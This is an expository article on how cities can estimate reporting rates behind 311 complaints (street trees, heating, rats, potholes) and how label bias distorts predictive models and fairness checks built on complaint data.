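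The observation window has to close before the event ends, since nobody reports a tree limb that is already gone. Liu and colleagues close it at the inspection, the work order or 100 days, whichever comes first. The length of the window may depend on the reports, because the city may inspect a tree sooner if many people complain about it. Their main theorem shows that the estimate is still valid as long as the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports that have already arrived. Closing the window at the last report violates this condition, because it discards the days without reports that follow. In a simulation with a true rate of 2 reports a day, doing so produced estimates of about 9, while the correct window produced 2.0. Simply counting reports gave estimates from 1.2 to 6.0, depending on how many events there were.

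### Street trees in New York

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New York's parks department received between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The department marks duplicates only for trees it inspects, so the main analysis covered only 81,638 events. The department also supplied scrambled names, phone numbers and email addresses so that the researchers could drop repeat calls from the same person, which would otherwise count as independent reports.

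A regression then related the reporting rate to the kind of problem, the inspector's assessment of the tree and the borough. These are the average delays it implies between the event and the first report, for a tree of average size:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, highest risk score (12) | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition, risk score 9 | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
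| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition, risk score 5 | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The differences in reporting time between kinds of problem make sense. People report dangerous trees quickly but take months to report root damage, much of which is underground. The differences between boroughs are harder to trust because they depend on an extra term in the model.

Most trees in the data never get a second report, and the number of such trees is higher than a Poisson process would produce. Liu and colleagues therefore add a zero-inflation term, the probability that an event can only ever generate one report. They suggest that a request to prune a tree for construction work may matter only to the person who makes it, and that an official may mark a damaged tree to show that the city already knows. They estimate the probability at 0.66, so the model assumes that about two-thirds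 of events cannot generate a second report.

Their appendix repeats the analysis without this term, and Manhattan's reporting rate is then only 3 percent higher than Queens's, instead of twice as high. With those coefficients, the same formula gives an average delay of about 12 days for the worst hazards in both boroughs, compared with 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens in the main model. Liu and colleagues describe the results of the two models as similar. That is a fair description of the differences between kinds of problem, since people report hazards several times as fast as illegal damage in either model, but not of the difference between Manhattan and Queens.

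The raw counts don't show which version is right. Manhattan's trees drew fewer reports each than Queens's (1.12 against 1.31), but inspectors reached them sooner (a median of 2.25 days against 5.50), which left less time for duplicates. The zero-inflated model better fits the large number of trees with no duplicates, but it fits the few trees with many duplicates less well than the plain model does. With a single zero-inflation term for the whole city, a borough with an unusual share of one-off personal requests could appear to have an unusual reporting rate. The borough gap persists under other checks, such as changing the 100-day limit or treating all anonymous callers as the same person.

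Subject to that caution, the main model estimates that the median time from the event to the repair for the highest-risk trees is about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. These figures add the estimated reporting delay to the recorded waits for an inspector and a crew, so the city could close part of the gap by working faster, even if nobody reported any sooner. In the Bronx, people report dangerous trees quickly, but the city is slow to deal with them. The parks department was considering several responses, including giving priority to trees that had probably gone unreported for a long time and sending inspectors to places with low reporting rates.

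### Checking the delays against a storm

Researchers usually can't check an estimated delay because nobody knows when the tree broke. Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York around midday on August 4, 2020, was an exception. The parks department received 15,266 requests that day instead of the usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues took noon as the time of the damage and compared the actual delays over the next ten days with those predicted by a version of the model with a separate effect for each census tract.

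Across 30 groups of trees sorted by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, and the predictions were only slightly too long. For individual trees the correlation was 0.20. The method can therefore identify which groups of trees people report quickly, but it predicts the delay for any one tree poorly. The test covers only ten days, so it cannot check long delays, such as the 111 days for root damage. People also behave differently after a storm, when they are looking for damage and the city is asking them to report it.

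A comparison with voter turnout is less convincing. Liu and colleagues combined their estimates for income, race, education, age and renting into a score for each census tract, and found a correlation of 0.33 with turnout. Almost any score built from those variables would correlate somewhat with voting, whether or not it captured who calls 311. *What 311 Calls (Cannot) Tell Us about Political Engagement* (Urban Affairs Review, 2017) reports very little correlation between neighborhoods' raw call rates and turnout. Raw call rates depend on both how many problems occur and how often people report them, so this result does not refute the tree estimates, but it suggests that turnout is a poor way to check them.

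### Chicago, and the limits of the method

Chicago marks duplicate reports whether or not anyone has inspected the problem, which removes one weakness of the New York data. Liu and colleagues used 949,352 Chicago requests about streets, lights and water from March 2019 to July 2022. People again reported urgent problems fastest. Open fire hydrants had the shortest implied wait for a report, at less than a day, and one broken traffic light at a busy junction drew 162 reports.

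The social pattern was only partly the same in New York and Chicago. In New York, people reported trees faster in tracts that were whiter, richer and better educated. In Chicago, reporting was slower in richer and better-educated areas, and the share of white residents made no difference when the researchers considered it alone. In both cities, reporting was faster in denser areas and areas with more Hispanic residents, and slower in areas with more Black residents or a higher median age.

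The method depends on strangers coming across the same problem and reporting it separately. That is reasonable for a pothole, but it does not work for bedbugs or a cold apartment, where the only possible witnesses live together or next door and may talk to each other. If one tenant tells her neighbors that she has called 311, they may not bother, and the lack of duplicates will look like a low reporting rate. If a tenants' association asks everyone to call, the extra duplicates will look like a high reporting rate.

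Even for public problems, an estimate based on reported events may overstate how often such problems are reported. A fallen tree limb on a busy corner and one behind a parked truck may look identical in the data, but the one on the corner is more likely to get a first report and so enter the sample. The estimated reporting rate will then be too high for fallen limbs in general.

### A model for cold apartments

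Boxer and colleagues studied the case where duplicates are least reliable. They used 1,636,248 records of heat and hot water complaints in New York from October 2010 to May 2018, for buildings with at least two apartments. For each building and heating season, they checked whether anyone complained. They treated the true state of the heating as a latent variable, which the model has to infer because the data do not record it.

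The model has two parts. One predicts whether a building has a heating problem during the season from its structure, such as its age, depth, basement and boiler. The other predicts whether a household calls 311 if there is a problem, from the traits of the neighborhood, such as rents, ages, race and languages. If $a$ is the probability that one household calls, and each of the $u$ households decides independently, the probability of at least one call from the building is

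$$1-(1-a)^u.$$

In a neighborhood with average traits, the fitted value of $a$ is about 0.077. At that value, a two-unit building with a heating problem has a 15 percent chance of producing a complaint and a 20-unit building has an 80 percent chance, even though the households in both are equally willing to call. Building size alone could therefore explain much of the apparent lack of reporting in areas of small houses.

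The researchers fit the two parts together with a procedure called expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess at the coefficients and uses them to work out how likely it is that each quiet building had a problem. If $p$ is the probability of a problem based on the building's structure, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{no call})=\frac{p(1-a)^u}{p(1-a)^u+(1-p)}.$$

For a building of average structure, $p$ is about 0.18. If nobody calls, the probability of a heating problem falls to about 16 percent for a two-unit building and 4 percent for a 20-unit building, because silence from 20 households is much stronger evidence that the heat is on. The procedure then refits the coefficients, counting each building with no calls partly as having a problem and partly as not having one, in proportion to that probability. The new coefficients give new probabilities, and the cycle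 repeats until the results barely change. Boxer and colleagues repeated the fit on 200 random resamples to see how much the coefficients moved. They also tested on partly artificial data whether the procedure could recover coefficients they had set themselves.

The estimates suggest that heating problems are most common in the Bronx and Upper Manhattan. Problems are most likely to go unreported in areas with small buildings. Among buildings with no complaints, those in Lower Manhattan are especially likely to have had a heating problem. Boxer and colleagues use the results for neighborhood totals, not to identify individual cold buildings as models that predict unreported events do.

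Such results are hard to check, as one area on Staten Island shows. Its three residential buildings have 265 apartments for elderly people, and residents made only 12 heating calls in eight seasons. The model gives the buildings a high probability of unreported problems because buildings with similar structures tend to have heating trouble and areas with many elderly residents tend to call less. That may be right, but so few calls would also be expected if the boilers worked well.

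#### Buildings that call less than expected

Someone in a large building will almost certainly complain at some point in a winter, so whether anyone called reveals little about the building. Boxer and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on buildings with at least one complaint. They estimated how long each problem lasted, from the first call until the city closed the complaints. They counted new calls within two days as part of the same problem if, for instance, the inspector had been unable to get in. They then calculated the number of calls per apartment per day and ranked each building against others of similar size with problems of similar length in the same winter. For example, they would compare a four-unit building with nine bad days only with buildings that had four to seven units and eight to fifteen bad days.

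If calling habits were the same everywhere, each neighborhood would have a similar mix of high and low ranks. Many areas of Queens and the Rockaways had more low ranks than that. Low ranks were associated with more elderly residents, more households with children, higher rents and more people with limited English, whether they spoke Spanish or an Asian language. But each effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of elderly residents lowered a building's rank by less than one percentile point.

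This approach avoids having to guess which quiet buildings are cold, but it only counts time after the first call. If tenants put up with the cold for two weeks before anyone complains, those two weeks are left out, and the tenants can appear to have reported promptly.

### Who under-reports?

The tree and heating studies have opposite results on race. In the tree data, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of Black residents is associated with a reporting rate about 4 percent lower. In the heating model, the same increase raises the estimated chance that a household calls from 7.7 to about 10.5 percent, the largest effect of any neighborhood trait. Earlier results on the same kind of heating complaints, from Kontokosta and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later model, suggested the opposite relationship.

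| Study | Problem | Areas with more Black or minority residents | Areas with higher incomes or rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, New York | Street trees | Report more slowly (Black residents) | Report faster |
| Liu and colleagues, Chicago | Streets, lights and water | Report more slowly (Black residents) | Report more slowly |
| Boxer and colleagues | Heating | Report more (Black residents) | Report less |
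| Kontokosta and colleagues | Heating | Report less (minority residents) | Report more |

One possible explanation is that people are more likely to report serious problems than minor ones. A family without heat in January has a much stronger reason to call than someone who passes a damaged tree. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Kansas City by Kontokosta and Hong, which compared pothole complaints with scheduled street surveys. It found that low-income and minority neighborhoods were less likely to report street conditions and nuisances but gave priority to more serious problems. The victimization survey also found that Black victims reported a larger share of violent crimes than white victims did. A neighborhood could therefore report few damaged trees but many broken boilers.

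Reporting rates may also depend on whether a problem is public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a tree, including commuters and tourists, so the rate for a Manhattan street partly reflects who passes through. Only a building's own tenants are likely to report its heating, and tenants who pay high rents may have a superintendent who fixes it before they contact 311. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because richer areas of Chicago were slower to report potholes and street lights, which are as public as New York's trees.

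Neither explanation accounts for the conflict between the two heating studies, which probably comes partly from how Kontokosta and colleagues chose their comparison. They compared 19,317 buildings that had a predicted violation but no complaint with 7,498 that had a complaint but no predicted violation. Property value was among the strongest predictors in their model of violations, so buildings in low-value areas were more likely to land in the "under-reporting" group and buildings in high-value areas in the "over-reporting" group, whatever their tenants did. There were also nearly three times as many supposedly under-reporting buildings as buildings that had received any violation in the three previous winters. Some of the supposedly under-reporting buildings must have had heating problems that tenants never reported, but many probably had adequate heat.

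Boxer and colleagues omit property value and assume instead that neighborhood traits affect whether people call but do not affect whether the heating fails once the model accounts for the building's structure. This assumption lets the model separate $p$ from $r$. It would be wrong if landlords spent less on boilers in some neighborhoods than on identical boilers elsewhere.

Suppose that neglect doubles the share of two-unit buildings with heating problems in one neighborhood, from 18 to 36 percent, while households there remain as willing to call as households elsewhere. The share of buildings with a complaint also doubles, from 2.7 to 5.3 percent. A model that predicts problems only from a building's structure would still put the share with problems at 18 percent. It can match the complaints only by raising its estimate of a household's probability of calling from 7.7 to 16 percent. The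 model then makes the neighborhood appear unusually likely to report problems and underestimates how many of its apartments are cold.

Boxer and colleagues point out that Black residents and Spanish speakers with limited English tend to live in areas with large buildings, which nearly always produce at least one call. They also suspect that these areas have more frequent and more serious problems, and they do not claim that Black neighborhoods report more readily. The formula for the chance of at least one call accounts for building size only if neighbors decide independently whether to call. If they don't, some of the effect of size ends up in the neighborhood coefficients. This is a good explanation for the results in Spanish-speaking areas, which seemed to report more in the main model but less when the researchers compared buildings of similar size.

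It works less well for Black residents. In the comparison of similar buildings, areas with more Black residents still had more calls per apartment per day. Black residents made up 18 percent of the population around buildings in the areas with fewer calls than expected, compared with 31 percent around all buildings with complaints. Comparing similar buildings holds the length of a problem roughly constant but not its severity, and people presumably call more often about an apartment at 45°F than one at 65°F. These data therefore can't show whether areas with more Black residents had more calls because the heating was worse or because residents were more willing to call. Indoor temperature readings from a random sample of apartments could, and Boxer and colleagues say that even a small set of readings would help test their model.

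For now, a city would be mistaken to use a reporting rate estimated from trees to correct heating complaints, or to apply a New York rate in Chicago. The tree study gives fairly good evidence about which problems people report slowly, but much weaker evidence about which people are slow to report them.

### Going out to look

The most direct way to estimate a reporting rate is to find the problems first and then check which ones people reported. O'Brien, Sampson and Winship (2015), in *Ecometrics in the Age of Big Data*, did this in Boston, where they wanted to measure physical disorder from more than 300,000 requests to the city's hotline. According to O'Brien's account, neighborhood audits identified 244 street light outages, and the public works department assessed the condition of every sidewalk in the city. The researchers compared these findings with the hotline records to estimate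 each neighborhood's "civic response rate", which is how likely people there were to report an outage or a broken sidewalk.

An audit lets an analyst estimate the reporting rate without duplicate reports or assumptions about who has good boilers. If surveyors find 20 dark street lights and residents have reported 8 of them, the rate is 40 percent. But audits are expensive, and SSRC's *How to Navigate the Data Deluge*, written by members of the Boston team, says that no city has had a full survey of this kind more than twice in a decade. The 244 outages were also too few to estimate a separate rate for each of Boston's 542 census block groups.

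The researchers therefore looked for signs of civic response in the hotline database itself. In *Public and Private Spheres of Neighborhood Disorder*, O'Brien and Sampson (2015) estimated each neighborhood's response rate as the proportion of residents who had a registered account and had used it to report at least one public problem, not just personal needs such as bulky-item collection. They then adjusted the neighborhood's count of complaints by that rate. O'Brien and colleagues had calibrated the adjustment against the litter their surveyors saw on the streets. After that, they could update it from new hotline data without another street survey, and measure disorder every two months for a census tract or every six months for a block group.

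This takes little extra work, but the correction is less reliable for problems less like those the surveyors saw. The team applied it to graffiti and trash, which any passerby can report, as with broken sidewalks, but also to pests and illegal rooming houses, which are mostly visible to the people inside. The conflict between the tree and heating results is a reason to doubt that one rate fits both kinds of problem. The Boston team later found that the civic response rate reflected both knowledge of 311 and willingness to use it, and an inclination to report problems in public spaces. A tenant can report mice without that inclination.

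The correction can also go out of date. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Residents, Algorithms See Different Problems* reports that requests from Jamaica Plain, a Boston neighborhood, rose by 234.5 percent after the city redesigned its 311 app in 2015. Street conditions there can't have worsened that much. If a new app changes who registers and what they report, the old relation between registered accounts and the true reporting rate may no longer hold, and only another audit can show whether it does.

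An audit based on a single visit also underestimates the reporting rate. A surveyor who walks down a street on one evening is much more likely to find a light that has been out for two months than one that the city fixes in two days, and lights stay out longer when nobody reports them. Unreported outages are therefore overrepresented in the audit unless surveyors return often enough to catch the short ones.

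## What a model learns from complaint records

Few agencies have surveyed their residents or audited their streets, so most analysts who want to predict heating failures or rats train their models on unadjusted complaint records. These models predict complaints rather than the problems themselves. How badly they mislead an agency depends on how much reporting rates vary compared with how much the problems vary.

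### What the score means

Take a group of buildings that look identical to the model because they have the same $x$, and let $q$ be the share of them with a report. If the model gives them all a score of $s$, its average squared error is

$$q(1-s)^2+(1-q)s^2=q(1-q)+(s-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $s=q$. Training adjusts the scores to make an error of this kind as small as possible, so a flexible model with plenty of data ends up with a score close to $q$ for every group.

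If nobody reports events that did not happen, $q$ is $p(x)\,r(x)$, the probability of the event times the reporting rate. If some people do, let $f(x)$ be the probability of a report from a place without an event. The score is then

$$s(x)=p(x)\,r(x)+f(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr).$$

False reports matter most when the reported problem is rare. Suppose that 100 of a city's 10,000 buildings have a dangerous boiler. Tenants report half of these boilers, and tenants in 1 percent of the other buildings report a boiler that turns out to be fine. The city then receives 50 true reports and 99 false ones, so a model trained on them will mostly predict where tenants worry about boilers.

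### When the ranking reverses

An agency that cannot trust the size of the scores may still hope that they put places in the right order. They do if $r$ and $f$ are the same everywhere, and if there are no false reports, the order can survive some difference in $r$ as well. If failures are more common in area A than in area B, A keeps the higher score as long as

$$\frac{r_B}{r_A}<\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

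The ranking reverses when people in B report failures so much more readily that the ratio of reporting rates exceeds the ratio of failure rates.

Suppose A and B have 1,000 buildings each. The heat fails in 20 percent of the buildings in A and 12 percent of those in B, but tenants report 30 percent of the failures in A and 70 percent in B. The records contain 60 failures in A and 84 in B. Failures are 1.7 times as common in A, but tenants in B are 2.3 times as likely to report them, so the model ranks B first. It would rank A first if tenants in B reported fewer than half of the failures there.

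The city can do 100 inspections and sends them all to B. If the inspectors pick buildings at random, they will find about 12 failures in B, but they would have found 20 in A. They find about 8 fewer failures because of the wrong ranking. The difference is larger if the city wants to find failures that nobody has reported, which is often the reason for building such a model. Among buildings without a report, A has 140 failures in 940 buildings and B has 36 in 916, so 100 random inspections would find about 15 failures in A and 4 in B.

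Complaint data are therefore safer for problems that vary a lot from place to place. In the victimization survey's pooled figures, victims in rural areas reported violent crime about 1.3 times as often as victims in cities. A city with twice as much violence per person as a rural county will still rank above it in police records, but a city with only 1.2 times as much will not.

### Why ordinary tests miss the error

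Analysts usually test a model on records held out from training. But these complaints come from the same callers as the rest, so a model scores better by predicting who calls.

The table compares two models of areas A and B. The first, trained on reports, gives buildings in A a score of 6 percent and buildings in B a score of 8.4 percent. The second is a hypothetical model that gives them their true risks, 20 and 12 percent. The table reports squared error, where lower is better, and AUC, which measures ranking. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5.

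| | Squared error on reports | AUC on reports | Squared error on true failures | AUC on true failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on reports | 0.067 | 0.54 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
| Model that knows the true risks | 0.077 | 0.46 | 0.133 | 0.57 |

The better model scores worse than guessing on the only test the city can run, so a sensible analyst would reject it. A larger test set would make the analyst more confident in the wrong choice.

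*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar result with real data. It combines 9.6 million of New York's 311 reports with about a million inspection ratings for five kinds of problem, including street damage and rodents. The researchers tried to include only inspections that the city had not made in response to a report. A model trained only on reports predicted later reports fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54, but its estimates of the inspectors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the actual ratings. A model trained on both reports and inspections had correlations of 0.24 with reports and 0.53 with ratings. Someone who chose between the two by their accuracy on 311 data would therefore have picked the one that was much worse at estimating the inspectors' ratings.

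The comparison somewhat favors the second model, because its training gave priority to the ratings, while the first model was trained without any. But a city with only 311 records also has to infer conditions without ratings.

### Fairness checks on biased labels

Many agencies also check whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. This check can fail too if they count mistakes using the same labels. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the reported heating failures in both areas but only 20 percent of the unreported ones, because in the training data those buildings looked as if their heat was working. Measured against the records, the model catches 80 percent of failures in each area. It actually catches 76 of 200 (38 percent) in A and about 74 of 120 (62 percent) in B.

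*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows more generally that if label errors are equally common in every group, a model with equal error rates on the recorded labels also catches an equal share of the true positives in each group. If label errors are more common in one group, a model can meet the fairness rule of equal error rates on the recorded labels and still violate it on the true labels.

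In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) present a system they designed to sort complaints to New York's Department of Buildings. They trained it for fairness as well as speed, but the fairness term compares the number of complaints the system escalates in each neighborhood with the number it receives there. If the system escalated half the complaints from A and half from B, this term would show perfect equality, even though the system would have escalated 15 percent of the failures in A and 35 percent of those in B. Aldridge and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend correcting the complaint counts for reporting rates first.

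In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate how much hidden label error would overturn a finding about the fairness of tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. The label is rearrest, so a person who reoffends without getting caught counts as someone who did not reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody gets arrested for a crime they did not commit, which gives the formula $p(x)\,r(x)$ with arrest in place of a report. To keep the mathematics simple, they also assume that the police catch every Black reoffender but miss some white ones. The missed white reoffenders represent any difference between the two groups in the chance of getting caught, and the researchers do not believe the assumption literally.

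Fogliato and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial risk score. In 2016 ProPublica journalists showed that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, Black defendants were more likely than similar white defendants to have had a high score. The tool's defenders replied that it was well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed this with a standard statistical test, but found that the tool would fail the test if there were as few as 20 uncaught white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10. If uncaught reoffenders made up at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score, it would take 30.

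Hidden cases can also make a fair tool look unfair. The researchers built their own risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that it overestimated the risk of white offenders. The overestimate would disappear if the police had failed to catch 1,001 white reoffenders, or 6.9 percent of all those who reoffended. In that case, an agency that adjusted the score to lower white offenders' risk would introduce a bias.

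These are worst cases, because the calculation puts the hidden reoffenders wherever they change the result most. They show that rearrest data are too weak to establish that COMPAS is well calibrated, but not that it is badly calibrated. The data are also too weak to establish its accuracy. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, but if 12 percent of them were uncaught reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51, hardly better than guessing, to 0.84. How serious the problem is depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that differences in policing have little effect on who gets arrested for violence, and much stronger evidence that they affect who gets arrested for drugs.

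### When more information makes a model worse

Model builders often include every available input and rely on training to discount the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when labels are biased, this can improve a model's fit to the label while making its predictions of the true outcome worse.

The main example compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. A crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes. If neighborhoods otherwise have little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to commit another. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighborhood as an input will give them a higher risk score.

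The same thing can happen with complaints. Imagine a quiet area where tenants report 30 percent of heating failures and a vocal area where they report 90 percent. In both areas, half the buildings have an old boiler that fails in 60 percent of winters and half have a new one that fails in 10 percent. The model does not know how old the boilers are, but it knows whether a building had a complaint last winter. These are the figures for buildings that had none:

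| | Quiet area | Vocal area |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a failure next winter | 33% | 27% |
| Score from a model that knows the area | 10% | 24% |
| Score from a model that does not | 16% | 16% |

The lack of a complaint is weaker evidence of a good boiler in the quiet area, so buildings without complaints are at greater risk there. Including a building's area as an input makes the model predict complaints better but rank these buildings in the wrong order of risk. Without that input, the model rates them equally, which is still wrong but gives a smaller average squared error on true failures.

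To state the result, let $Z$ be the extra input and $X$ everything else the model knows. Suppose the model's prediction is a straight-line function of $Z$ once $X$ is fixed. Leaving $Z$ out then gives an equal or smaller mean squared error on the true outcome $Y$ whenever

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid X)\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{Cov}(R,Z\mid X)$$

have opposite signs, where $R$ is the label. In other words, among cases that otherwise look alike, the input goes up with the label and down with the truth, or the reverse. This can't happen if the label is the true outcome plus random noise that has nothing to do with the inputs. In that case Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information never hurts, as the usual advice assumes.

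An analyst can calculate the covariance with the label from the data, but would need to know the truth to calculate the covariance with it. The researchers show how much this matters using 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who really reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and the larger one did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data could not show which assumption was right.

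Medical data gave a clearer answer because they include a measure of health as well as of cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version, made to protect patients' privacy, of the data from Obermeyer's study of the algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of illness. They trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health, which excluded past costs and demographics. However many places the care program had, the smaller model picked more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Changing the label to a measure of health would be better, but an agency that has only a biased label can at least leave out inputs that mostly predict the bias.

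The obvious inputs to leave out of a complaint model are an area's past call volume and anything that predicts who calls, such as rents or the languages people speak. But if those inputs also predict bad boilers, removing them loses information about which boilers are bad.

### The Washington rat test

A research team in the Washington, D.C., government took most of these precautions and then checked the result in the field. In *A Cautionary Tail*, Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018) wanted to find rat infestations that nobody had reported to 311. Requests for rat control had more than doubled in two years, to 5,015 in fiscal year 2017, but requests made between August 2015 and August 2017 came from fewer than 30 percent of the city's census blocks.

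Casey and colleagues predicted whether inspectors who answered a request would find rat burrows, whereas other researchers had predicted the requests themselves. Inspectors found burrows about 46 percent of the time. Casey and colleagues labeled a block 1 if inspectors found a burrow there after at least one request in a three-month period. They left 311 history out of the inputs and used things that rats need, or that go with them, such as dense housing, restaurants, old buildings, bad alleys, sewer grates, parks and construction sites.

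The best version was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each month from August 2016 to August 2017, the team trained it on earlier months and tested it on the next three months. Inspectors had found burrows at about 74 percent of the 100 highest-scoring locations, an improvement on 46 percent.

Then four code enforcement inspectors visited 100 locations in October and November 2017, whether or not anyone had called. The team chose places with scores between 0.5 and 0.9, partly to avoid sending inspectors on pointless trips. Over the same six weeks, the team also compared the scores with what pest controllers found when they answered new 311 requests.

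| Share of locations with burrows | Score 0.5–0.6 | Score 0.8–0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After a new 311 request | 56% | 74% |
| In the field test | 48% | 46% |

On the 311 requests, the model had an AUC of 0.71 and its scores were close to the actual rates. In the field test, inspectors found burrows at 48 percent of locations, and the rate was not visibly different at locations with high scores.

If the scores were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, they implied that about 70 of the 100 locations would have burrows. The inspectors found burrows at 48, a gap too large to be due to chance. The claim that the scores had no relation to the findings is less certain, because the team planned for only 25 inspections in each score band, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points.

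Different teams also did the inspections. The code enforcement officers were trained to spot rats but were not certified pest controllers. Both teams visited 25 of the 100 locations because somebody happened to call 311 during the test. The pest controllers found burrows at 16 of the 25 and the officers at 14, but both teams found them at only 11. Disagreement on that scale would hide much of a real trend. It would not explain why the overall total was so low, since the two teams found burrows at nearly the same number of places.

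The shortfall most likely occurred because the model had learned only about blocks where somebody called. Residents usually call because they have seen something, so among old blocks with overflowing trash, those with a caller are more likely to have burrows. Leaving 311 history out of the inputs could not fix this, because calls had already determined which blocks were in the training data. The test does not show whether poor or minority neighborhoods had more hidden infestations. It also left out blocks with low scores, where a model of this kind would miss infestations.

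### Complaints and trapped rats in Chicago

*Public Complaints Reflect Rat Relative Abundance Across Diverse Urban Neighborhoods* (Murray, Fyffe and colleagues, 2018) concluded more optimistically that complaints are a useful guide to where rats are. The researchers worked with a pest control company to trap rats in 13 of Chicago's 77 community areas, and compared the catch with the number of rat complaints in each area over the previous year. They set ten trap stations in each of two alleys per area and caught 61 rats in two months. The traps caught more rats in areas with more complaints, and differences in the catch accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in complaints (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.67).

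The study supports a weaker claim than that. The complaint figures are raw counts, not counts per resident, and population density predicted them almost as well as the rats did (0.65). Thirteen areas are too few to tell whether people complain more where there are more rats, or whether crowded areas have more of both. The researchers needed rats for another study, so the company set its traps in the two alleys with the most complaints in each area. The trapping is therefore poor evidence of whether there were rats in alleys where nobody complained.

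Some areas look like examples of under-reporting. Washington Park, where the median household income was about $22,000, had 128 complaints, while South Lawndale had 1,056 and the same catch per trap. Forest Glen, with a median income above $100,000, had 404 complaints and almost no rats. These catches are tiny (about five rats in Washington Park), so no single comparison means much. But the researchers' best model for predicting the catch also found that, among areas with the same number of complaints, those with more rented homes had more rats. Murray and colleagues suggest that tenants and absent landlords take less care to keep rats away. The same pattern would appear if tenants reported fewer of the rats they saw, and the researchers mention that tenants may fear their landlords or complain to them instead of the city.

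Later evidence partly supports this second reading. *I don't feel safe sitting in my own yard*, a survey of Chicago residents during the COVID-19 stay-at-home order, found that most respondents had not reported the rats they saw and that their answers did not match trends in 311 complaints. *Urban rats are the 'fall-guy'* reviewed thousands of complaints to the city of Vancouver and found that most were about a wider neighborhood problem, with rats mentioned as a symptom of it or a reason to address it.

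The Washington and Chicago results are compatible because the two teams used the data to answer different questions. Murray and colleagues compared large areas whose yearly complaints ranged from 34 to 1,944. Over such a range, large differences in rat numbers can be visible despite moderate differences in reporting. Casey and colleagues wanted to pick out single blocks, mostly ones without a complaint, from a group that the model had already classed as likely to have rats. They did not use the number of complaints. In their field test, officers found burrows at 14 of the 25 locations with a new request (56 percent) and 34 of the other 75 (45 percent). We would expect such a difference if complaints carry some information, but the numbers are too small to prove that they do.

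In New York, Balachandar and colleagues compared rodent reports with ratings from inspections that they believed no complaint had triggered, and found that the reports helped predict the ratings for census tracts. A city can reasonably use rat complaints to decide which part of town needs more pest controllers, but it should be much more careful about using them to predict which unreported blocks have rats.

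### Potholes in Kansas City

How much difference would biased complaints make to what a city actually does? Kontokosta and Hong (2020), in *Bias in smart city governance*, estimated this for potholes in Kansas City, Missouri, where the city has scored the surface of 29,884 stretches of street from 0 to 100. They divided the city into squares 500 meters wide and calculated how many street complaints each would produce if everyone reported at the same rate:

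$$\text{expected complaints}=u\times\frac{100-S}{100}\times L\times H,$$

where $S$ is the average street score, $L$ the length of street, $H$ the number of properties and $u$ a citywide average. They called a square "under-reporting" if it had fewer complaints than this and "over-reporting" if it had more.

The 407 under-reporting squares had worse streets, and residents there were less satisfied with their streets. Their median income was about $36,000 and 34 percent were white, compared with $77,000 and 80 percent in the 583 over-reporting squares. The exact classification depends on the assumption that complaints should rise in a straight line as a street's score falls, so that a street with a score of 40 should draw twice as many as one with a score of 70. If drivers only complain once a street is really bad, the formula predicts too many complaints for streets in middling condition.

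The researchers then allocated the same total of about 1,665 pothole repairs in three ways: by number of complaints, by street condition, and by complaints adjusted for each square's reporting rate.

| Neighborhoods by income | Median income | Repairs by complaints | Repairs by street condition | Repairs by adjusted complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | $25,738 | 413 | 543 | 626 |
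| Second quarter | $42,977 | 453 | 425 | 395 |
| Third quarter | $59,492 | 397 | 378 | 323 |
| Richest quarter | $97,885 | 401 | 319 | 320 |

If street condition is the right standard, following complaints would give the poorest neighborhoods 130 fewer repairs than they should get, a shortfall of nearly a quarter. Kontokosta and Hong prefer the adjusted complaints, which they consider the fairest method, but these give the poorest neighborhoods 83 more repairs than their street condition justifies. The adjustment multiplies a square's pothole complaints by its expected street complaints and divides by its actual ones. If potholes make up the same share of street complaints everywhere, the actual complaints cancel out, leaving only the formula for expected complaints. The city might as well use the street scores directly, though it would have to keep them up to date.

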